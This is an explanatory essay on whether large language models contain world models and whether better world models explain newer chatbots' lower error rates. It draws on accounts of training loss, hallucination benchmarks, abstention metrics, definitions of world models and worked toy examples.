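# World models in large language models and whether they explain falling error rates

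## How language models learn from text and how their errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train them largely on text, yet the models answer questions about geography, medicine or chess, and researchers disagree about how. On one view, training produces a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged or changes and that the model uses to produce its answers. On the other view, the model relies on stored text and many heuristics, which are local rules that give the right output in many cases without representing the structure behind them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the first view. In a passage quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that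 a network learns a compressed, usable representation of that world by learning to predict the text. A further claim is that newer models make fewer errors because their world models are better.

Judging either claim takes some knowledge of how a model learns and of how researchers count its errors.

### Tokens, layers and the loss

Before a model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce a longer passage, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

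A language model computes its predictions with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer revises that list by mixing in information from other tokens. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", this mixing step, called attention, lets information about "class" reach the position of "it". The lists of numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

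A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are computed anew for each input. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes, the model computes an internal state for every position in the text at every layer, each position can draw only on earlier ones, and the answer is produced from the state at the last position after the final layer. Because the model is a computer program, researchers can record, replace or restore any of these states. They can therefore test directly whether a network contains a world model, which is rarely possible for claims about human thought.

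Training sets the weights. At each point in the training text, the procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and it sums up the result in a single number, the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token N | all earlier tokens)]

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 adds nothing, 0.9 adds 0.11, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.61. A three-token passage with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 has a loss of about 1.80, most of which comes from the token with a probability of 0.01. An optimisation algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

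The loss falls when the model gives more probability to what people wrote, whether that was a correct date, a misprint or a popular misconception, because the formula does not account for whether the text is true. Cleaning up the text would help, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that training on error-free text would still produce errors. Their proof distinguishes two sources of these errors.

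The first source of errors is content that follows no pattern. A model can learn grammar and spelling from other examples because they recur everywhere, but it can't infer a private person's birthday that way. In a simplified setting, a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text makes up answers at a rate roughly equal to the share of training facts that occur exactly once, or higher. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries occur repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

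The second source is a model that suits the task badly. Language models receive tokens and not letters, which makes counting letters awkward. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. (There is one.)

The division matters for the dispute about world models because a world model could reduce only some kinds of error. An internal map of a region could help a system answer questions about distances that are not in its training text. But a system can't work out a stranger's birthday from any internal map, so even a perfect world model would not reduce errors of that kind.

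### Pretraining, post-training and search

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they minimise the loss above over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document the whole process in *Olmo 3* for a family of models with public data and code. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering material, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Other developers use more text, and the model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

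A model's training length is the number of tokens it has processed in training, counting repeats. Its size is its number of weights (parameters). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes the gap between its larger and smaller models on knowledge tests to size, on the grounds that more parameters let a model retain more of what it encountered in pretraining. A newer system may be larger, have a greater training length, or both, and any of these could lower its error rate.

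Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Ettinger's team used three steps that are now common:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- preference tuning, in which it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones, for instance those that a program can verify.

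In Laubrock's tests of six base models and their post-trained versions, post-training mainly changed how the models turned what they represented into answers. In several cases it also altered the representation itself, so the results only partly support the influential view that post-training adds little to what a model represents and mostly teaches it how to respond. Laubrock used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a chosen property from a model's activations. When the task was to judge whether a statement was true, with and without negation ("is not"), the probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, including several base models whose own answers did not use this information. Post-training corrected those answers. On a second task, telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones, post-training on average made the answers worse, although the probes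 showed that the models represented the relevant information. A model can therefore start making fewer errors, or more, with little change in the information it holds about the subject.

A system that answers closed-book uses only its trained weights and the question. A system with web access also runs a search and adds text from the pages it finds to the question, which changes the model's activations but not its weights. The same model can have quite different error rates in these two conditions, so comparing an old system without search to a new one with search measures the combined effect of changing the model and adding search.

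### What counts as an error

A factual error is a false statement presented as true. Researchers call it a hallucination when it is plausible and made up. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer. A reasoning error is a faulty step, either a miscalculation or a conclusion that does not follow from the previous steps. A step can be faulty even when every fact it uses is correct.

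One kind of error can become less common while another becomes more common, so a report that errors fell should specify which kind. Ettinger's team compared their Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, with the previous generation's Instruct model of the same size. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 49.2 to 96.2. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts about people, places and works, it dropped from 37.2 to 30.9.

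Web access introduces another kind of error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) discusses a standard distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the documents or instructions the user supplied. A system can misreport a correct page or faithfully repeat an incorrect one.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used OpenAI test with 4,326 short questions that each have one accepted answer. Responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too. Advice to look it up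 online counts as not attempted. The later *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps the same three grades. Marking is imperfect because some questions are faulty (about 3% of SimpleQA's, Wei and colleagues estimate) and because tests that require an exact match can reject a correct answer if its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers.

Declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known, is abstention. With three grades come three rates, all with the full number of questions as denominator:

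- accuracy is right answers divided by all questions;
- the error rate is wrong answers divided by all questions;
- the abstention rate is unanswered questions divided by all questions.

The shares of questions that a system answers correctly, answers wrongly and leaves unanswered add up to 100%, so the error rate is 100% minus accuracy only for a system that always answers. Two systems with similar accuracy can therefore have very different error rates. In an invented example, System A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while System B answers 70 of the same questions and gets 58 right and 12 wrong.

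| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 58 / 12 / 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Error rate | 40% | 12% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 40% | 17% |

B makes less than a third as many errors as A, although it gives fewer right answers. B does not need more information about the subject to do this. If A declined 30 questions, of which it would have got 2 right and 28 wrong, its record would be identical to B's. To choose those questions, A would need a signal that identifies its own unreliable answers, which is different from a better model of geography or medicine.

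The choice between the systems depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −p, then A scores 60 − 40p and B scores 58 − 12p. A scores higher when there is no penalty, but B overtakes it once p exceeds 1/14, or about 0.07.

Real systems show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, even though it answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. *KGHaluBench* (2026) provides a clearer example with two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both gave responses that fitted the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often.

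Published figures also use other denominators under similar names. In *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), the "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right. By that formula A scores 100% and B about 29%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a justified abstention as an accurate response, so B's accuracy would be 88% if the 30 questions it declined had no supportable answer. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, and percentages from different papers often cannot be compared.

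### Two separate questions

Whether a language model contains a world model is a question about its weights and activations, and neither its training method nor a good test score settles it. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing except predict tokens. A training objective shapes what a system does but doesn't fully describe it. Good test scores can lead to the opposite mistake of overestimating what a system has learned. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and did well on photographs like those in its training set. It had learned, among other things, to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions.

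World models can explain the fall in errors only if language models have them, but having them is not enough. Older systems may have had world models of similar quality, and newer ones may make fewer errors because they decline more questions, look more things up or check their steps. For world models to explain the fall, they must have improved between the older systems and the newer ones, and that improvement must have turned wrong answers into right ones.

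## What counts as a world model or a domain model

Whether world models have improved depends on what counts as one, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. Two people can therefore accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether the network has a world model.

### From a tide predictor to neural networks

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He meant that the model works in the same way as the process in whatever respects matter at the time, even if the two look different. For example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the tide did at a given place.

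Craik divided reasoning into three steps. A person translates an external process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the world. This lets an engineer find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. Craik suggested that the brain does the same with patterns of neural activity, so that an animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings can try out several actions in the model before taking one. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates.

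Five years later the American psychologist Edward Tolman argued for something similar in rats. Many of his colleagues held that a rat learns a maze as a series of responses to stimuli, while Tolman thought it builds a map. In one experiment, rats learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened a fan of new ones, and the rats most often chose one that ended about four inches from the old entrance to the food box. A learned series of turns would not explain that choice. Tolman distinguished narrow maps, which contain a single path to the goal, from comprehensive ones, and pointed out that the difference shows only when the surroundings change.

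Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, the late-1960s program SHRDLU could answer questions about a small world of blocks, but handwritten models did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Interest revived with neural networks, which can learn a model from data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still argues for the older kind. His example in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* is video game software, which keeps an explicit record of characters, locations and inventories. The computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu's programs for text adventures also have an explicit model, which stores rooms and objects in a graph.

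### Simulators, video systems and internal structures

Researchers who build agents use "world model" for a learned simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to learn a compressed representation of a game-like environment, and then trained a small controller that used this network to choose its actions. The simulator computes

next state = f(current state, action)

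and an agent that has f can compare the results of several actions before it takes any of them. A survey also called *World Models* (2026) adopts this as its general definition. It adds that the simulator need not reproduce the environment in full and only has to represent what is useful for prediction and control.

In robotics and computer vision, the term often refers to systems that predict what a camera will record next. *WoW* (2025) uses a version of the formula above in which the actions are a robot's low-level control commands. It trains the system to reduce the difference between predicted and actual observations, and claims that this forces the system to internalise physical laws and the permanence of objects. Low prediction error does not establish that by itself, for the same reason that a good test score does not. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026)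 reports that Vincent Sitzmann of MIT thinks such systems will replace many of the separate tools of computer vision.

People who ask whether a language model has a world model mean an internal structure that nobody deliberately built. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that a network can be a world model in Ha and Schmidhuber's sense without containing one in their own sense. A language model can also serve as a simulator. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of a simulated household with 77% accuracy after three examples.

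### A town with nine junctions

A small invented town makes the difference between stored answers, heuristics and a map concrete. It has nine junctions and twelve two-way streets of equal length:

```
A — B — C
|   |   |
D — E — F
|   |   |
G — H — I
```

There are 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs of a start and a different destination. Suppose three systems must each give a shortest route for any pair.

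The first is a table with 72 stored routes. The second applies two heuristics. If the destination lies further east or west, it goes one junction that way. Otherwise, it goes one junction north or south towards the destination. The third has a map, stored as a list of the twelve streets, and a search procedure that finds a shortest route on it. All three get all 72 routes right, so no test on the town as it stands can distinguish them.

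The map can be built from fewer example routes than the table. The routes A–B–C–F–I, I–H–G–D–A, D–E–F and B–E–H together cover all twelve streets. A map drawn from these four routes is enough to answer all 72 questions, but a table built from them covers only four.

They also differ when the town changes. Suppose the table holds the same routes the heuristics produce, and the street between E and F closes. Twelve of the 72 routes used that street.

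| System | What it stores | What has to change | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 72 routes | 12 routes | All routes shortest, if someone supplies the 12 |
| Heuristics | 2 rules | 1 added exception | All destinations reached, 4 routes too long |
| Map | 12 streets | 1 street deleted | All routes shortest |

Eight of the twelve broken routes have an alternative of the same length. The other four, between F and either D or E, now need a detour of two extra streets. Looking up entries in the table produces none of these replacements. The exception added to the heuristics, "if the street ahead is closed, go one junction north and carry on", leads the traveller from E to I through B, C and F, although E–H–I is half as long. It would also be useless in the top row, where there is no junction further north. Once someone deletes the closed street from the map, the search procedure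 finds all twelve new routes, but until then it may keep sending people down that street.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

You can use the street map to find a way around a closed street, but not to predict where a bus will be in ten minutes. In his talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Jacob Andreas of MIT treats being a model as a matter of degree. Models differ in the range of questions they can be used to answer and in how much work the user has to do outside the model.

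His examples are models of the solar system. A reader can use a printed map to work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows how the planets move, so a user can turn the crank to find the next eclipse. But its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A simulator that computes the motions from the laws of physics can show this, but it needs far more computation and takes more work to set up.

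Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries. He thought they were starting to handle harder questions, but only when they had tools or could write out intermediate steps. Many newer models routinely write out such steps, so his placement probably fits quick answers better than answers worked out in steps.

### Four conditions

Writers who look for world models inside networks require different combinations of four conditions: a structure inside the network matches the domain, the system uses that structure, it can be used to answer new questions, and it is coherent.

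Matching is the condition closest to Craik's. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, require a structure-preserving representation of real-world processes. Li and colleagues put the requirement into mathematical form. Let w be a situation in the world, α the process that turns it into text, f₁ the part of the network that computes activations from the text, and g a simple function that reads something off those activations, such as a linear probe. The activations contain a world model if

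g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the situation. In other words, reading the description off the activations gives the same result as taking it from the situation itself. In practice Li and colleagues accept approximate equality. They insist that g be simple, because a complicated g could do the modelling on its own.

They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it off the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of some geography, so a map of cities found in a language model's activations may fail this condition. A world model counts as emergent only if it can't be read off the output just as simply. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment, so researchers learn little by finding sentiment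 inside it.

A system can contain a structure that matches the domain without using it. The evidence that a system uses the structure comes from interventions, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues' example is a network from 2017 that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit affected the tone but generally did not determine the next character, so it is a partial model at most.

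Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the third condition, that the structure must yield correct answers to new questions. Their definition concerns what is inside a network, and they don't assume that even perfect accuracy requires a world model. But they acknowledge that people often care about world models because they want to know whether success on a test will carry over to other cases. In the nine-junction town, good performance should carry over to new routes if the network has drawn a map from the four routes rather than just storing them.

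Coherence requires that all parts of the structure fit one possible state of the domain. Quanta Magazine describes today's language models as having "bags of heuristics" instead, some of which may contradict each other. Researchers have formally measured coherence, for example by testing whether all the routes a model produces could lie on one street map. Andreas mentions a related failure, in which researchers alter a language model's activations so that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, becomes the head of Apple, but its representation of Google does not change to match.

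Requiring full coherence may be too strict, however. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people who correctly apply a rule of the form "if P, then Q" in one setting often fail to apply it in another. If a single inconsistency ruled out a world model, people would lack one for many everyday subjects. It makes more sense to treat coherence as a matter of degree and ask how much a given task needs.

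The choice of conditions can decide whether a network counts as having a world model, even when nobody disputes the evidence. Li and colleagues note that a network trained on the board game Othello has an internal model of the board and also relies on brittle heuristics. By their criteria, it has a world model that explains part of its behaviour. Someone who requires coherence throughout could deny that the same network has one.

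### Understanding as structure or as ability

Philosophers and psychologists have a similar disagreement about understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, distinguishes two main accounts. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a world model, while on ability-based accounts it consists in what the system can do. Either account can add requirements about the system's history or subjective experience.

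The review illustrates the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements and answers 83% of the questions on a test correctly. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and scores 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better because it represents how distance depends on time. On an ability-based account that uses only this test, LOOK-UP understands them better. But if the test includes times missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails on those questions, and EQUATION can come out ahead on an ability-based account too.

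EQUATION has the better model but the higher error rate, 24% compared with 17%. A system with a better model can therefore make more errors on a particular test, depending on how many of the questions the stored answers cover.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish claims about a trained system from claims about an embedded one, which has access to resources such as the internet. This matches the distinction between closed-book answering and answering with web access.

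Not all philosophers accept that a world model amounts to understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses three cases from philosophy to argue that a system could track the world's states and the transitions between them and still lack human-level understanding. This objection does not affect the dispute about errors, because a world model could improve a system's answers whether or not it amounts to understanding.

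### A thermostat, an opening book and a false street

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and cools, switching the heating off and on. The strip tracks something outside the device and controls what the device does. Regulation of this sort has long been tied to modelling. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis, draws three ideas from Craik, which are regulation, structural similarity and prediction. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem that they took to show that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Li and colleagues reply that its premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. In any case, a thermostat does not need a world model. It tracks only the temperature and represents nothing about how the parts of the room are arranged or how heat moves between them. This tracking isn't learned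 either, because the temperature is simply the input.

A chess opening book lists early positions with a recommended move for each. Every position is legal and the moves may be excellent, so the book does well on accuracy and coherence. It fails on new questions because it has no reply when the opponent plays an unlisted move. Li and colleagues similarly think it unhelpful to call a table a model of tic-tac-toe, even if it perfectly predicts the next board. Chess programs often combine a book with a search that represents the board and the rules. Such a program uses the book on move 3 and its model of chess on move 30, and a language model could likewise recall one answer and work out another.

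Suppose the map of the nine-junction town wrongly includes a diagonal street from A to E. The search procedure will use it for every trip between A and any of E, F, H and I. Eight of the 72 routes will therefore be impossible, an error rate of 11%, while the two heuristics make no errors. The map is still a world model. It matches the town in most respects, the system uses it to answer new questions, and it is coherent because a town with that diagonal could exist. It would be incoherent if it listed the street as open from A to E but closed from E to A, in a town where all streets are two-way. Craik's remark that every model breaks down somewhere supports counting the inaccurate map as a world model, and so does scientists' reliance on idealisations such as frictionless planes. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate, but a definition that excluded every inaccurate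 model would exclude nearly all models.

### Domain models and their data

A domain model is a world model limited to one subject, such as chess, family relations or the streets of a city. A network can have a domain model of Othello without having anything comparable for medicine, so saying that a language model has a domain model is a weaker claim than saying it models the world in general. A general world model would have to cover many subjects and connect them, so that a fact about a city's rivers could affect an answer about its bridges.

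Li and colleagues call such a structure a local world model and define it by restricting w to a subset of situations. They speculate that researchers can hope to find only local world models in general-purpose systems. If they are right, better local world models could explain falling error rates only within their own subjects. A better model of geography, for example, would not explain why a system makes fewer mistakes about drug doses.

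A learned model can also be wrong because its data are incomplete, outdated or false. If no route in the training data uses the street between E and F, the system has no basis for putting it on the map. Four of its routes will then be longer than necessary, though none will be impossible. More routes of the same kind won't help, because they fit a town with the street as well as one without it. If the street closed after the data were collected, the map will still show it, and at least four of the system's 72 routes will be blocked. If many people have written about a diagonal street that does not exist, a system that learns faithfully from their texts will include it.

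A gap in a model does not have to cause an error. In Andreas's account of how a reader follows a story, the reader's picture includes what the text has established and leaves the rest open. For example, a sentence about buying a top for Jack does not establish the top's colour. A system with this kind of model could decline to name a colour rather than guess.

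## The argument that predicting text requires modelling the world

Developers do not write a street map or a family tree into a language model, so if a model contains such a structure, training on text must have produced it. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that training should do this, because a system can't predict text very well without modelling what the text is about. Critics reply that text alone carries too little information about the world, or that a system can predict it well enough by simpler methods.

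### What the proponents have written

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the objection that language models are not conscious because they model only text, whereas many theories hold that consciousness requires a model of the world. He replies that a system trained only to predict text may develop other abilities in order to do so. Natural selection favours only reproductive success, yet it has produced organisms that see, fly and model their surroundings. Likewise, the best way to predict text accurately may involve a world model. For example, a system would better predict conversations about the New York City subway if it had a robust model of the subway. Chalmers concludes that good enough optimisation over a broad enough range of possible models "ought to lead to robust world-models".

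The argument is about what sufficiently good training would produce. Chalmers treats whether existing systems have world models as an empirical question, and the systems he knew in 2023 often seemed fragile to him because they confabulated and contradicted themselves. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he was willing to say that a small network trained on moves from Othello games in effect models the board as having black and white tiles on particular squares. He treats an AI system's models of the world as the counterpart of a person's beliefs, partly to avoid asking whether the system has a mind. He sets a low standard for representation, since he thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature.

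Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he imagined a system that has read the book up to the sentence that names the culprit. He suggested that the system would need to understand the story to predict the name. A heuristic such as choosing the least suspicious guest would also get some of the names right. Sutskever has since stressed the limits of current training, and said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's models generalise far worse than people.

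The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein rely more on experiments than on what prediction requires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), they argue that language models meet the key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

*Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) describes the Worldformer, a program for text adventures such as *Zork*, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. The program represents the state of the game as a set of three-part statements, for instance that a chest is in the attic. It uses the current description, statements and available actions, along with the action taken, to predict which statements will become true and which actions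 will be possible next. Ammanabrolu and Riedl hoped these predictions would help an agent look ahead. For example, an agent that infers that a locked chest probably contains treasure has a reason to open it.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl trained the Worldformer on 24,198 examples from 27 games and tested it on 7,836 examples from nine others. Hand-written rules predicted 4.7% of the statements exactly, and the strongest earlier system predicted 32.8%. They report that the Worldformer did significantly better than earlier methods, though the strongest earlier system did slightly better on *Zork*, with 24.6% against 21.6%. The result does not show that predicting text produces a world model, because every training example came with the correct statements and the program did not have to discover from the text how to describe the game. They also supplied some general facts, such as that places do not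 move and that an object can be in only one place at a time.

Ammanabrolu's PEARLS Lab says on an undated project page that language models still struggle "to be effective world models" for agents that act in an environment. The lab also sees great potential in them, since people can build general models of the world by reading. Later results are better. The Decoder reports that two small language models predicted the next state of a simulated household with over 99% accuracy, and of a set of text adventures with about 70%. But researchers had first trained the models further on records of actions and their results, so this work also doesn't show how much a model learns from ordinary text.

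### Four premises

An argument that leads from text prediction to fewer errors needs four premises:

1. Training lowers a model's error in predicting text.
2. Very low error on varied text requires tracking what the text is about.
3. Training finds solutions that do this where the data support them.
4. Better world models yield fewer false statements.

Chalmers's reasoning covers the first three. In these texts, neither he nor Ammanabrolu uses world models to explain why newer systems make fewer errors. Chalmers comes closest when he treats confabulation and self-contradiction as signs of a fragile world model.

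Few people dispute that training lowers prediction error, but a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so the argument depends on the error on new text. The argument also concerns pretraining, so it applies most directly to base models, while the falling error rates mostly concern finished chatbots.

### What a low loss requires

Suppose that the people who write the text produce each possible continuation x with probability P(x), and that the model gives it probability Q(x). The loss on x is −log Q(x), which equals −log P(x) + log [P(x)/Q(x)]. Averaging both parts over the text that people actually write gives

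expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) and D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

H(P) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is even to a reader who knows all the probabilities. D(P‖Q) is the divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two match. Training can't change the entropy, so a model can lower its expected loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to the writers'.

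What people write depends partly on the state of the world, which the model does not observe. Let w stand for a possible state. An ideal predictor's probabilities then satisfy

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(w | text so far) × P(next | w, text so far)

with the sum running over all the possible states. In other words, the ideal prediction is an average of the predictions for each state, weighted by how likely that state is given the text.

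In an invented example, a commuter sends two messages a day. The first is "late" or "on time", and the second is "ferry" or "bridge", depending on how the commuter went home. The commuter takes the ferry only when the bridge is closed.

| State of the bridge | Share of days | First message is "late" | Second message is "ferry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Closed | 20% | 80% | 100% |

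Over 100 days, the first message will be "late" on about 8 days when the bridge is open and 16 when it is closed. The probability that the bridge is closed after "late" is therefore 16/24 = 2/3, and the ideal probability of "ferry" is 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 10% = 70%. After "on time", the bridge is probably open, so the probability of "ferry" is about 15%.

A predictor that ignores the first message gives "ferry" a probability of 28% every day and has an average loss of 0.59 on the second message. The ideal predictor has an average loss of 0.46, which is the entropy, and the difference of 0.13 is the divergence. So a predictor can lower its loss by taking account of the bridge, even if nobody writes that the bridge is closed. This is the strongest reason to accept that good prediction requires tracking what a text is about.

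### The same predictions without a bridge

But a table with two entries, "after 'late', ferry 70%" and "after 'on time', ferry 15%", makes the ideal predictions without containing any entry for a bridge. The table behaves as if it had inferred the state of the bridge, although it stores only how words follow one another.

The formula can't close this gap, because it is a rule of probability that holds whatever w stands for. It would still be true if w were the commuter's star sign. It specifies the ideal predictions but not how a system arrives at them.

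Longer texts require a much larger table. Suppose that twenty commuters report "late" or "on time" before the word to be predicted. The table needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ possible series of reports, a little over a million. A system that keeps a running estimate of whether the bridge is closed can handle all of them with a few numbers. A language model has limited weights and the possible texts are practically unlimited, so it can't rely on a complete table.

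A system that doesn't use the table could still take a shortcut. If the commuters are equally punctual, it could count how many of them were late and convert the count into a probability of "ferry". Chalmers notes that many philosophical theories tie what a state represents to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. On either basis, the count qualifies as representing the bridge, since it correlates with the closure and determines the prediction. But it contains nothing about where the bridge is or what it connects, so it is not enough for planning a detour. Very good prediction therefore requires sensitivity to the state of the world, but how much structure it requires depends on how varied the texts are.

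### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it gets by with general praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

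The story is a weaker case against premise 2 than it seems. The octopus fails because its data contained little or nothing about bears and weapons, but that also makes it a poor predictor of what the other islander would have written, and the premise concerns very good predictors of varied text. Language models learn from far more than two people's messages, including a great deal about bears. Bender and Koller tried the request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but that doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because a model could assemble such advice from similar passages in its training text.

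Their second example is closer to the issue. A model learns from a large collection of Java programs, without any record of what the programs do, and then has to say what a given program will output. Real collections of code also contain tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. William Merrill and colleagues (2021) showed mathematically that such statements are enough to learn the meanings in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If the value can depend on context, as it does in ordinary language, then in some cases no procedure can recover the meanings.

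In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model, meaning that it strings words together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean. Chalmers's distinction between training and the trained system is a reply to this objection, but it shows only that a model trained on word sequences could contain more than word sequences. In the bridge example, the description fits the table exactly and the running estimate less well, although both systems learn from the same messages and make the same predictions. One would have to look inside a system to find out which of the two it resembles.

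### Thought without senses

A related objection is that symbols have meaning only if they are grounded, or connected to the world through perception or action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem in 1990, and others have since applied it to language models. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), Chalmers sums up one version of the argument, which is that language models lack genuine thought because it requires senses and they have none.

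Chalmers's main reply is that thought does not require senses. He argues that a being that had never had any could still do arithmetic, reflect on its own existence and form abstract hypotheses about what causes its thoughts, though it could not fully grasp what red is. If it could also exchange messages with others, it could learn much more. The name "Obama" would reach it through a chain of speakers that begins with Obama himself, and Chalmers thinks this connection is enough for the being to think about him. He concludes only that a lack of senses would not prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

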